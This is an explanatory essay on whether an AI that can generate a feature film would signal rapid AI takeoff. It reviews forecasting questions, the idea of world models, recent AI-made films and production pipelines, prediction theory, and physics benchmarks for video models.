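# Would an AI that can generate a whole film imply rapid, self-accelerating takeoff?

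## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Text-to-video models are AI systems that turn a written description into moving pictures. AI forecasters have long asked when such a system will produce a full-length film of professional quality from one short request, and some of them think this would mean that a rapid, self-accelerating takeoff is near. They argue roughly that a system must be able to simulate how people and objects behave to keep a film coherent for two hours, and that a system that can simulate the world has the kind of understanding needed for science and engineering, including AI engineering. They conclude that by the time an AI can make the film, AI will be close to designing its own successors, which will speed up progress until machines far outstrip people.

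The main objection is that predicting what a world looks like differs from finding actions that achieve a goal in it. Someone who has watched thousands of chess games may be able to describe a convincing grandmaster game and still lose to a decent club player.

### Where the film milestone comes from

In early 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander posted a heavily traded version of the milestone on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Traders in *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full ...* bet on whether an AI will by then be able to produce a whole, high-quality film from a single prompt, such as "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The result should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film, though it may show signs of being AI-made in places "as long as it's pretty good". The system need not be publicly available, provided that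 someone confirms it exists.

Metaculus, another forecasting site, has similar questions with different tests of quality. *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) requires praise from critics, and is probably the one Alexander meant when he later wrote that Metaculus asked the same thing. The older *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1 ...* (2022) requires popularity with audiences, measured by whether the film tops the chart of a well-known streaming service. All of these questions are about a product, and nothing in their wording concerns simulating a world or automating research.

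Alexander did not think the product needed a breakthrough, either. In *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), written days after OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora, he sketched what he called the dumbest possible way to do it. He would ask the language model GPT-4 for a plot summary, have it expand the summary into a hundred-point outline and then into a hundred minutes of film, and send each minute to Sora. He granted that this would not yet work, because he doubted Sora could do sound and the actors would change from one block to the next. But he thought incremental improvement could solve these problems. If he was right, ordinary engineering could reach the milestone, which somewhat weakens the idea that it signals anything larger.

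### The terms of the argument

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, with or without an agent's actions as input. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the example of a baseball batter, who has too little time to watch a fast pitch all the way in and must swing at where the ball will be. *Generative prediction* means learning the distribution of some data (what is common or rare, and what goes with what) and drawing likely samples from it, much as a phone keyboard suggests the next word. *Optimisation* means searching among options for those that score highest on a goal, as a navigation app does when it compares routes and returns the fastest.

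An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts to the results. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and tries another path is a simple example. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A machinist who uses a lathe to cut parts for a more accurate lathe is doing a slower version of the same thing. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and "rapid" here means months or a few years. It would be like a colleague who joins in January as an average employee and outperforms the entire company by December.

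### How a video model learns

OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlines the method. One network compresses raw video, in space and time, into a smaller code. The system cuts this code into "spacetime patches", each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. In training, the engineers add random noise to the patches, and a second network learns to recover the clean originals from the noisy patches and a text caption. To make a new video, the system starts from a grid of pure noise and removes the noise step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. A decoder then turns the cleaned code into pixels. Asking a generative model for samples that fit a description is called *conditioning*.

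Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that Sora's network processes the whole clip at once and lets every patch exchange information with every other. He credits this for *object permanence*, which means that a dog in the video still exists after someone walks in front of it.

Training rewards closeness to recorded footage and never scores a video by whether a course of action in it worked.

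### Two things called a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent to play a simple car-racing video game. Two of its three parts were networks that made up the world model, with about 4.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers) between them. One compressed each frame into 32 numbers, called *z*. The other predicted the next *z* from the driver's action *a*, the current *z* and a running memory *h*, written P(z<sub>t+1</sub> | a<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>). Both learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without the game's score.

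Only the remaining part, a controller that chose the steering, acceleration and braking, had access to the score. It had 867 parameters, and a search procedure kept the parameter values that produced the best driving. With the full world model, the agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game. It averaged 632 with the frame-compressor alone and wobbled round the corners. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller entirely inside the world model's predictions of a shooting game, then moved it to the real game.

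Six years later OpenAI described Sora in similar language, though Sora was a different kind of machine. It took a caption, or an image or clip to extend, and returned up to a minute of video, and nobody steered it from moment to moment. OpenAI nevertheless argued that scaling up such models was a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". Its evidence included people who stayed consistent as the camera moved and a painter whose strokes remained on the canvas. The same report conceded that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that eating did not always leave a mark on the food. (OpenAI decided in March 2026 to wind down its video products, according to a Wall Street Journal report that traders on Manifold quoted.)

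Bai, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *From Masks to Worlds*, trace this shift in the term's meaning, from a simulator that serves an agent to a system that generates a world. They hold that a model must support a closed loop, in which an agent observes, acts and observes again, to be more than a "passive movie generator". *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead describes a progression of four generations, in which video generators acquire interaction and then planning. Robotics researchers tend to be stricter. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a world model to do more than produce plausible future images, because a robot needs to predict how different actions would change what happens. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is.

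The film argument depends on the ambiguity of "world model". A convincing film would be evidence of a world model in OpenAI's sense, but the conclusion about self-improvement requires something closer to the system Ha and Schmidhuber built, including its controller.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody appears to have published the whole inference from film to takeoff. It circulates as an informal argument. Peebles comes nearest to stating it. He told Sequoia Capital that, after at least one more large jump in quality, scientists might run biological experiments inside a model like Sora and dispense with the laboratory, and that video alone might be "kind of AGI complete" for building a general world simulator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about the full range of intellectual work that people do.) In a 2024 talk covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora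 is the "GPT-1 of video"*, he and his colleague Tim Brooks had already presented video simulation as a crucial step towards AGI. Neither statement goes on to self-accelerating progress. Reconstructed, the full argument needs four premises:

1. A convincing film requires an accurate world model.
2. An accurate world model amounts to general intelligence.
3. General intelligence of this kind can do AI research.
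4. AI research done by AI accelerates itself.

The case for premise 1 is that learning to predict footage forces a network to understand the world, because footage obeys physics and a network reproduces it better if it represents that physics. Peebles's favourite example is a basketball player who misses a free throw. In Sora 2, he says, the ball usually rebounds off the backboard, rather than bending into the hoop to satisfy the prompt. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus rejects the premise. In *Sora's Surreal Physics*, he calls Sora a model of how images change over time and denies that it models "what entities do in the world". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the method. The Decoder reports that he considers predicting the world pixel by pixel wasteful and expects the approach to fail, because continuous sensory data leave too much uncertainty to handle.

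A trader on Manifold remarked that going from a tenth of a second of video to a full second takes a massive amount of learning about physics, while going from one year to ten takes only a little. That seems broadly right. If so, a good short clip already requires most of the physical knowledge that premise 1 appeals to, and a two-hour film mainly adds plot, character and continuity.

The main objection to premise 2 is that prediction is separate from optimisation. In the car-racing agent, the part that predicted how the track would unfold was not trained to raise the score. But the same experiment gives the argument some support, because once a good model of the environment existed, 867 parameters and a search procedure were enough to do the optimising. So the dispute is over how much has to be added to a simulator before it can pursue goals, and whether a small addition would still be enough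 for a goal harder than staying on a racetrack. It matters here that Ha and Schmidhuber's model took actions as input from the start, and that the game supplied a score.

Someone could accept both of those premises and still doubt premise 3. AI research consists largely of code, mathematics and long training runs, and very little of it can be filmed. Peebles himself calls video a weak medium for phenomena that can't be filmed, such as quantum mechanics. When asked about Sora's theoretical limits, he wondered whether it could simulate a cluster of AI chips, and assumed that the computing power running the model would limit the computation inside the simulation. On that view, a video model could show a researcher at a desk with results on the screen, but the results would be made up unless something had actually computed them.

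Premise 4 has nothing to do with films. Whether automated research accelerates depends on how much further progress each advance makes possible, and on how much experiments and hardware slow the work. Developers are already testing this, mostly with language models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that the industry had yet to reach full recursive self-improvement and that people still chose the research goals. Someone sceptical of the film argument can therefore still believe in rapid takeoff, and the film argument depends on its first three premises.

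### What counts as generating a film

The strength of Premise 1 also depends on the kind of film. In a *human-edited AI film*, AI generates the shots, and people prompt, select and assemble them. People supply the continuity, so the finished film is weak evidence about what any model can keep track of. One stricter question on Manifold excludes such films, even those in which a person only picks the best next shot.

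A *prompt-to-film pipeline* uses several models, usually directed by a language model, to turn one prompt into a finished film without human selection. Alexander's GPT-4 and Sora scheme was of this type. A trader on Manifold reads his question as allowing such a pipeline, with any number of models, as long as one person could order a thousand films with twenty seconds of prompting each. The language model handles the story, so the video model only has to sustain one shot at a time. In practice, the line between such a pipeline and human editing is blurry. The maker of a 2026 film described in *Can an LLM make a feature-length movie on its own* let the language model Claude Fable 5 run the video generation for hours, but still had to help.

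A *single-model film* would come from one model that keeps track of one consistent simulated world throughout. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* illustrates the idea with a version of *Titanic* in which every frame is held in three dimensions, so that a viewer could stop at any moment and look at it from elsewhere on the ship. A film made that way would support premise 1 far better than other kinds of film would. But the forecasting question does not require it, and a pipeline looks easier to build, so the milestone may well be met by a film that gives little evidence about world models.

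### What "imply" could mean

On the strictest reading, it is logically impossible for a film-making AI to exist without rapid takeoff following. This reading requires all four premises to hold without exception, and a single film-making system that cannot do research would refute it.

A causal reading requires less to be true. On this reading, the film model would cause takeoff because developers would use it, or something built from it, to improve AI. The claim then depends on whether a world simulator is a useful part of an automated researcher, and whether it speeds up AI research enough to matter.

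The film might instead be evidence for takeoff without causing it, as a falling barometer is evidence for rain. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the film would be if takeoff were near than if it were not. In an invented example, someone who gives a one-in-ten chance that rapid takeoff is near, and thinks the film is three times as likely in that case, should raise that estimate to one in four after seeing the film. If the film is equally likely either way, the estimate should not change.

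A natural argument for this reading runs in the opposite direction from the four premises, from self-improvement to the film. A commenter on Manifold supposed that AI models would soon start to improve their own capabilities, and could not see what would prevent a full-length film after that. The film would then be a by-product of self-improvement, and its arrival would be a sign that self-improvement had begun. But that sign is informative only if self-improvement is the usual cause of such a film, and Alexander's pipeline is a way to make one without it.

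## How close have AI systems come to making a whole film?

By November 2026, AI had generated the footage for at least three feature-length films, none of them from a single prompt. The makers, or language models working under them, wrote thousands of prompts, threw away most of the footage and joined the rest together. How close AI has come to making a whole film depends largely on how much of that work still needs people.

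### Films that people put together

"Hell Grind", an action film about four street thieves on the road to hell, runs for 95 minutes. Higgsfield, a San Francisco startup that sells filmmaking software built on other companies' video models, made it to advertise that software to Hollywood. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, the film took two weeks to make and cost $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. Creative Bloq pointed out that Higgsfield showed the film at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival in May 2026, not at the festival itself, as the report said. The production figures also come from Higgsfield, so they deserve some caution.

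Fifteen people in Kazakhstan did the work, and many of them have a director's credit. Instead of directing actors, they prompted video models such as Google's Veo 3. "You can't go into AI and say make me a 95-minute cool video," said Adil Alimzhanov, Higgsfield's content lead. Each prompt averaged 3,000 words and produced about 15 seconds of footage. It specified the visual style, lighting and type of camera, and included instructions to respect gravity and inertia, with "no floating props". Higgsfield's software wrote much of this text from a page of the script. If the hero's eye twitched wrongly or the camera stopped short, the team changed the prompt and tried again. They ran 16,181 generations to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes of the film.

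In August, Higgsfield released "The Cully Hill Boys", a 110-minute film that recreates real performers from licensed photographs and voice recordings. ASCII.jp's *実在キャストをAIで再現* (2026) reports that it cost about $2 million, half of it for computing. A team of 28 spent about four weeks on it, preparing more than 100 locations and about 1,000 other assets.

These numbers don't show people dropping out of the process. Fifteen people for two weeks is 30 person-weeks, or about a third of a person-week per finished minute of "Hell Grind". "The Cully Hill Boys" took about 112 person-weeks, or one per finished minute. It was probably harder to make because its characters had to look like real people, so the comparison doesn't mean the tools got worse. But a studio that wanted to show off its software still put more people on the second film.

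### A film directed mostly by a language model

A hobbyist let Claude Fable 5 run video generation for hours at a time to see how far a language model could get on its own. The result, from July 2026, is a roughly 108-minute adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*.

Making the film took twelve models from five companies. Fable wrote the code, coordinated the other models and reviewed their work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the routine labour. Gemini 3.5 Flash watched the footage, a speech-recognition model checked the sound, and other models drew reference pictures, read the narration and composed the music. Veo 3.1 generated most of the video. The system produced 6,358 clips and used 849 in the final cut. At $0.10 a second, the price of Google's Gemini Omni Flash at the time, the finished film would have cost about $650 to generate, or about $5,100 including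 the rejected footage.

The maker called the result a failure but didn't blame a lack of agency. Fable could supervise long runs, fix software faults and revise the storyboard without help when given permission. It was much worse at judging time. Its first storyboard came to 49 minutes, for a book that takes five hours to read aloud, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed it without objecting to the length. Fable also kept trying to fit several actions and a conversation into eight-second shots.

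The video models also made mistakes. Veo turned the book's pig-like monsters into ordinary pigs, mixed up left and right, and gave lines to the wrong characters. Retrying was of limited help because a shot that had failed once was much more likely to fail again. Fable often got mediocre work back from another model and couldn't determine whether its own instructions or the other model was at fault.

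The language models also lost track of corrections. After watching a cut, the maker would write around 400 lines of them. The models dealt with the biggest groups of problems and then treated the job as finished, so errors the maker had already reported were still there on the third or fifth viewing.

One viewer found the scenes mostly physically plausible, but often couldn't see why anything was happening and found almost no continuity between cuts. Another noticed two characters admiring a waterfall while facing away from it. These are mostly failures of story and continuity, but there were also physical errors, such as a man eating a glass that had turned into a biscuit.

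### Short clips and drifting faces

The best methods in 2025 could produce only 5 to 16 seconds of video at a time, according to *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation* (Elmoghany, Rossi and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026, Observer's *The Creator of Snapchat's Viral Face Filters ...* (2026) described Higgsfield's clips as typically three to ten seconds long. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which became generally available in November, makes clips of up to 15 seconds, up from 10 in the previous version, Mediasat reported. Users can extend these clips by 3 to 10 seconds at a time, to a maximum of 30 seconds, according to Higgsfield's *Creator Hub*. The newest version of Higgsfield's own filmmaking tool, which Higgsfield (2026) promoted in late October, generates 30-second scenes in one go, up from 15.

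The longest clips in these products roughly doubled in about a year, but a 110-minute film would still need 220 of them. Feature-length films became possible because people and language models got better at joining clips. The current clip length probably isn't a hard limit, since OpenAI reported minute-long samples from Sora as early as 2024, but the computation needed grows quickly with length. If a network compares every patch of a video with every other patch, as Sora's does, a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. A 95-minute film is 380 times as long as a 15-second clip, so it would need about 144,000 times as many. Engineers can skip most of the comparisons, but the video is then more likely to become inconsistent with what it showed earlier.

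Films can be made from short clips because they cut often. The 253 shots in the first 25 minutes of "Hell Grind" last about six seconds on average, well under the 15 seconds that each generation produced. In the Hodgson film, the average clip lasts 7.6 seconds. Making one shot match the next is a harder problem than clip length.

Video companies tend to describe consistency between shots as a mostly solved problem. OpenAI, in an account of Higgsfield's use of its models, wrote that characters used to drift and longer sequences used to break down, but that recent models could keep shots visually continuous. But in Continental Wire's *I Made a Short Film in Ten Days*, a newcomer who used Higgsfield in late 2026 recalls faces that grew rounder from one shot to the next, a pocket square that appeared from nowhere, and furniture that had moved when the film cut back to a room. Generating a shot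 again didn't always fix these errors, and each attempt cost more money. The writer finished a six-minute film and concluded that making a whole feature alone was "still a real challenge".

Small error rates also add up over a feature. If all of "Hell Grind" were cut at the same rate as its first 25 minutes, it would contain about 960 shots. If one shot in a hundred had a visible error that nobody caught, the audience would see about ten bad shots. A six-minute film with the same error rate would probably have none or one.

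### How a pipeline holds a film together

In the simplest prompt-to-film pipeline, a language model writes the script, an image model draws the characters, a video model animates each shot, and a program joins the shots. In September 2026, Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation* named two weaknesses of such pipelines. One is *identity drift*, in which a character's appearance changes as the film goes on. The other is *cascading failure*, in which a mistake at an early stage spoils everything after it. If the image model draws a scar on the wrong cheek, for example, every shot based on that picture will repeat the error.

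One of the systems behind Google's post replaces the chain with a loop. Do, Song and colleagues (2026) call it A²RD, and it builds a long video one segment at a time in a cycle of four steps:

1. *Retrieve*: the system looks up what it needs from a memory that tracks the video's progress in more than one medium.
2. *Synthesize*: it generates the next segment, switching between methods of generation to keep the action natural and the picture consistent.
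3. *Refine*: it improves the segment before moving on.
4. *Update*: it adds the new segment to the memory.

If a woman in a green coat leaves a kitchen early in a film and comes back half an hour later, a video model that is given only the last few seconds of footage has no record of the coat's colour or where the table stood. A system with a memory can retrieve both and give them to the video model as references. Do and colleagues describe this as separating creative generation from enforcing consistency.

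Another Google system makes some of the director's choices. *Co-Director*, by Song, Song and colleagues, shows several versions of a story generated from the same prompt. The system varies the creative strategy, narrative style and visual style, and generates the story again for each combination. One version, for instance, combines an informational strategy, an analytical narrative and a minimalist look. Google Research says its combined framework works autonomously and overcomes both drift and cascading failure, but that is the developers' own assessment.

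Higgsfield sells a similar product called Supercomputer. A user describes the video in ordinary language, and an agent splits the job into steps, chooses a model for each, shows the price and starts work once the user approves. It might first generate a picture of a character, then give it to the video model Seedance 2.0 as a reference for a scene. In an October press release, Higgsfield (2026) said the agent uses language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as specialised video models. On its *Supercomputer* page, the company offers a "5-10 minute film", with the agent handling the script, cast, scenes, music and edit. It also offers a narrower service that turns a topic into a narrated 2D animation of up to 15 minutes.

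In all these systems, much of the continuity comes from outside the video model. A stored picture preserves the character's face and a written script preserves the plot.

### The ten-minute videos of October 2026

In mid-October, OpenAI announced that Higgsfield had raised its limit on video length from one minute to ten with the help of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. If a single model had generated ten minutes of continuous video, that would have been a very large jump from 30 seconds. gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) interpreted the announcement that way, calling the feature "native generation" and treating Astra as the system that produced the frames.

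That reading is almost certainly wrong. Higgsfield's *AI Long Video Generator* page says its long videos "are built from scenes", which users generate one by one, extend and join. Astra isn't a video generator. Dreamina, another video platform, describes it in its *GPT-6 Astra Review* (2026) as a model for reasoning, coding, research and using software tools. OpenAI had shut down its Sora 2 video models on 24 September, according to its *Video generation with Sora*.

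*AI 长视频时代来临*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a more plausible account of Astra's role. It reports that Astra lets Higgsfield's creative agents use outside tools for complicated work such as 3D modelling, which Higgsfield says keeps characters, scenes and visual details consistent. A 3D model of a room could help with the problem of the moving furniture, because the table stays in the same place in the model however often the film cuts away. But the modelling software would then store the room's layout, and the video model would only have to render it.

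IT之家 reports that Higgsfield's team uses Astra to make instructional videos of more than ten minutes for its YouTube channel, with much less manual work than before. This format is easier than drama because a narrated lesson can change its pictures every few seconds without confusing viewers, while a drama's characters have to stay consistent from shot to shot.

### Who does the choosing?

Information theory gives a rough way to measure how much selection went into these films. One *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one option out of *N* takes log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so picking one out of 64 takes six bits, because halving 64 six times leaves one.

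For the first 25 minutes of "Hell Grind":

16,181 generations ÷ 253 shots ≈ 64 tries per shot, and log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits

For the Hodgson film:

6,358 clips ÷ 849 kept ≈ 7.5 tries per clip, and log<sub>2</sub> 7.5 ≈ 2.9 bits

The second film's maker had a hobbyist's budget, met diminishing returns from retrying, and let many faulty clips through, so the film's lower figure is not a sign of better video models. The Kazakh team could afford to throw away 63 generations for every shot they kept. Another difference is that people chose the clips for "Hell Grind", while language models did much of the choosing for the Hodgson film, with its maker sending corrections after each cut.

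The calculation assumes that every try was drawn from the same distribution, but the "Hell Grind" team revised their prompts between tries, so later tries were probably better than earlier ones. If the final prompt for some shot succeeded one time in four, selecting from its results would account for only two bits, and the rest of the improvement would have come from rewriting. The six bits also leave out everything the team put into the prompts in the first place, and a 3,000-word prompt contains far more than six bits. The ratio of tries to shots therefore measures how much footage the team rejected, and gives only a rough idea of how much they contributed.

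A pipeline would have to automate looking through dozens of attempts, recognising a good one and, if there isn't one, working out how to change the prompt. In both films, this optimisation happened outside the video model.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to generating so many attempts. Google charges $0.07 a second for 720p video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so 64 clips of 15 seconds cost about $67. Generating 64 clips for each of the roughly 960 shots in a 95-minute film would cost about $65,000, which is very little for a studio. But the extra attempts help only if a judge can tell which are good, and such a judge is harder to get than the money. In the Hodgson film, models reviewed the storyboards, footage and sound, and still approved work that any attentive viewer would have rejected.

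### Which kind of film exists

Human-edited AI films exist. "Hell Grind" and "The Cully Hill Boys" are both feature-length, and their makers finished them in weeks, though they may not be good films.

Prompt-to-film pipelines exist for short, forgiving formats. Higgsfield's service can turn a topic into a 15-minute animated explainer, if it works as advertised, and Google's systems can turn one prompt into several versions of a story. The nearest attempt at feature length is the Hodgson film, which needed repeated human correction. Its maker considers it a failure, and it falls far short of the quality the Manifold question requires.

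Nobody has come close to making a whole film with a single model. The longest clips that current products can generate in one go last about half a minute, and longer videos depend on reference pictures, scripts and sometimes 3D models to stay consistent.

A feature-length pipeline mostly lacks a language model that can judge footage, keep track of timing and remember 400 lines of notes. Better video models would also help, since fewer shots would need a second try. But if AI can make a whole film because language models have learned to direct, the film will be better evidence of progress in language models than of progress in simulating the world.

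## Does making a convincing film require understanding the world?

Premise 1 of the film argument is that a convincing film requires an accurate world model. A system that has only learned what usually happens on camera could make most scenes convincing, but learning why things happen could also let it handle scenes unlike any in its training data. The film argument needs something close to this causal understanding, because research mostly deals with cases nobody has seen before.

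The evidence so far suggests that making a convincing film requires about as much understanding of the world as its audience can check. That is a fair amount, because people notice when a ball passes through a table or a character forgets who her husband is, but it is much less than a scientist needs.

### The case for yes: predicting something means reproducing its cause

The best argument for premise 1 comes from writing about language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made it in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT, and in their basic training they learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. Yudkowsky thinks a system trained this way on human writing could become cleverer than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

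One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Someone can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, researchers get the numbers in a paper's results section by running an experiment, but the model has to work them out from the description. Yudkowsky cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

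The argument also applies to video. Footage depends on physics and on what people intend. If a man in a film slips a knife into his sleeve before dinner, a model that has inferred his plan will predict the next scene better than one that has only learned what dinners look like. A perfect predictor of films would have to track what every character wants, knows and wrongly believes.

Some people reply that a system trained only to predict can't understand anything. Scott Alexander, who posted the film question on Manifold, answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that this confuses two levels of description. He argues that a person is a predictor of sensations at the same level where an AI is a predictor of words. This seems only partly right to methodologically minded critics and supporters alike, because it removes a reason for denying that predictors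 understand but doesn't show how much any given predictor understands.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's post found a related gap in his claim that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being a human. One objected that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the signals from a human retina well enough to get by as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. A model can also train on a very hard task and remain bad at it. So Yudkowsky's argument supports a strong conclusion about perfect predictors, which nobody is going to build. For imperfect ones, it shows that training keeps rewarding deeper understanding as long as that understanding reduces the error.

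### The last bits of prediction

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to the unexpected abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3, is the usual source for the optimistic view that training strongly rewards understanding the world. It argues that a model first learns easy patterns, such as spelling and grammar, after which most of its remaining errors can be fixed only through understanding. The last small gains in prediction therefore require the deepest understanding.

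A standard formula makes this more precise. The average error of a predictor, in bits, has two parts:

average error = H + D, where D = Σ p(x) log<sub>2</sub> [p(x) / q(x)]

Here *p(x)* is the true probability of each continuation *x*, and *q(x)* is the probability the model gives it. *H* is the randomness that no model could predict. *D* is the extra error from the model's wrong probabilities, and it is zero for a perfect model. The last-bits argument is about what remains in *D* late in training.

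Suppose a detective novel has five suspects. A model that writes fluent prose but hasn't followed the plot gives each suspect a 20% chance of being the murderer, while a model that has followed the clues gives the right one 90%. When the detective names the murderer, the second model's error is lower by log<sub>2</sub>(0.9 / 0.2), or about 2.2 bits, a reduction that required understanding the whole book.

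The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly suggests that small improvements could be disproportionately valuable. The last few words a model gets wrong may determine whether it solves a hard problem.

But the same example shows what is wrong with the argument. If the novel has 100,000 words, 2.2 bits comes to about 0.00002 bits per word. A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, asks readers to suppose that most of the abilities people care about depend on reductions in error this small or smaller. More data and computing power might then eventually produce those abilities, but it could take a very long time. Language models have become far more capable since the post was written, but partly because developers used other kinds of training, so this progress doesn't settle how much prediction alone would have achieved.

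For video, the share of bits that depends on following the plot is probably much smaller. A two-hour film streamed at 5 million bits a second takes up 36 billion bits, most of which describe texture, lighting and motion. The murderer's identity still accounts for about 2.2 bits, or one part in 17 billion. Even if following the plot saved that many bits at 10,000 moments in the film, the total saving would be less than a millionth of the film's bits.

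This calculation is rough, because the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how unpredictable a film is. Video models also train on compressed video, which has lost some fine texture, and engineers can weight the training towards large-scale structure. These choices might improve the ratio a thousandfold and still leave the plot with very little influence.

Training on short clips makes things worse. A model trained on clips of a few seconds never has to predict who the murderer is in a mystery, because the clues and the answer are never in the same clip. A model trained on whole films would at least have to make that prediction.

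### The case for no: an audience checks plausibility

Yudkowsky points out that predicting one particular thing takes more intelligence than generating a realistic thing of the same kind. This weakens the case for treating film as a milestone, because making a film is a generation task. Training a video model is closer to prediction, since the model has to recover particular recordings. For example, to predict footage of a real burglar opening a safe, a model would need the code to that safe, whereas any six digits would do in a film.

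A video model may therefore know more than its films require, but the films won't show it.

The science in films is also largely invented. A screenwriter can have a scientist cure a disease by staring at a spinning molecule until she gasps. A model that learned from such scenes would know what a discovery looks like on screen, with the late night, the crowded whiteboard and the sudden smile. The formula on the whiteboard only has to look like a formula. In some scenes, accurate knowledge would even make predictions worse, because film cars explode when someone shoots them and spaceships roar in a vacuum. (Whether a model could do real research by simulating researchers is a separate question, which comes later.)

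TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* applies this objection to Genie 4, a Google model that generates worlds a user can move around in. The article argues that a model can convincingly depict a ball rolling down a hill without knowing any physics. It adds that Genie 4's worlds stay coherent for only a few minutes before details drift and objects change or vanish.

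The claim about the ball goes too far. People are quite good at spotting bad physics, at least when they have something to compare it with. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) showed people a real clip next to an AI-generated one and asked which was more physically plausible. Across eight models and 200 comparisons, people picked the AI clip three times. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and a cinema audience doesn't have a real version to compare with. Still, a film that fools attentive viewers for two hours must get a lot of everyday physics right.

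Motamed and colleagues also describe the objection that a video model only watches, so it may struggle to tell what causes an event from what merely comes before it. A child, by contrast, learns what holds up a tower of blocks by pulling one out. This objection seems weaker than it sounds, because a lot of footage shows people pulling out blocks, and a model can learn from their experiments even if it can't choose its own.

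### How well video models predict real experiments

By October 2026, the best scores for unmodified video models on the Physics-IQ Verified test were in the forties, out of 100. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), by researchers at Yonsei University and Microsoft Research Asia, lists a score of 42.7 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super when it starts from a single image. Magi-1 scores 48.4 when it starts from a short video, which is easier because the video shows how things are already moving.

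Motamed and colleagues designed the original test, Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments, each twice and from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck in the middle. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. A model gets the first three seconds of the video, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to generate the next five. Unusual set-ups like the duck are meant to catch models that only reproduce common patterns.

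The scoring compares the generated video with a video of what really happened. *Spatial overlap* is the area where both videos show movement, divided by the area where at least one does. A generated video scores lower if the dominoes beyond the duck fall. Two other measures also account for when the movement happens and how much there is, and a fourth compares the videos pixel by pixel.

Real experiments vary too, so the second recording sets the standard. Physics-IQ Verified calculates the score for each video as

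score = ¼ [S<sub>g</sub>/S<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>g</sub>/T<sub>r</sub> + W<sub>g</sub>/W<sub>r</sub> + E<sub>r</sub>/E<sub>g</sub>]

*S*, *T* and *W* are the three measures of overlap, and *E* is the pixel error. The subscript *g* marks a comparison of the generated video with the first recording, and *r* marks a comparison of the second recording with the first. Each fraction is capped at 1. In the original study, the average spatial overlap was 0.678 for two real recordings and 0.204 for the best model.

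That model, Google's VideoPoet, had an overall score of 29.5 on the original test. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, even though its videos looked the most realistic. Motamed and colleagues measured realism by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that can process video, to pick the fake from pairs of real and generated videos. It was right about Sora's videos only 55.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They found no significant link between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models, and concluded that visual realism does not imply physical understanding.

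This finding is in one respect weaker than its reputation suggests. It covers only eight models, too few to rule out a sizeable link, and relies on an AI judge rather than a human audience. Sora also lost marks for cutting to a new shot when the prompt asked for a still camera, which is a failure to follow the prompt, not a physics error. When Motamed and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of models for physical plausibility, people preferred the model with the higher physics score in three of four pairings. They preferred VideoPoet to Sora by 19 to 6. So what looks plausible to people seems to track the physics to some extent.

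*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 198 test videos in the original Physics-IQ test and found unclear prompts for 69 of them. In 59 videos, the scoring picked up movement unrelated to the experiment. The new version corrects both problems and changes the scoring formula, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Their results for Sora 2 show that a score can depend heavily on things other than a model's grasp of physics. On the original test, with the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, four times as much as its predecessor. In April 2026 the same product scored 12.7. Prompts that gave firmer instructions about the camera raised the score to 25.3, mostly because the camera then moved less.

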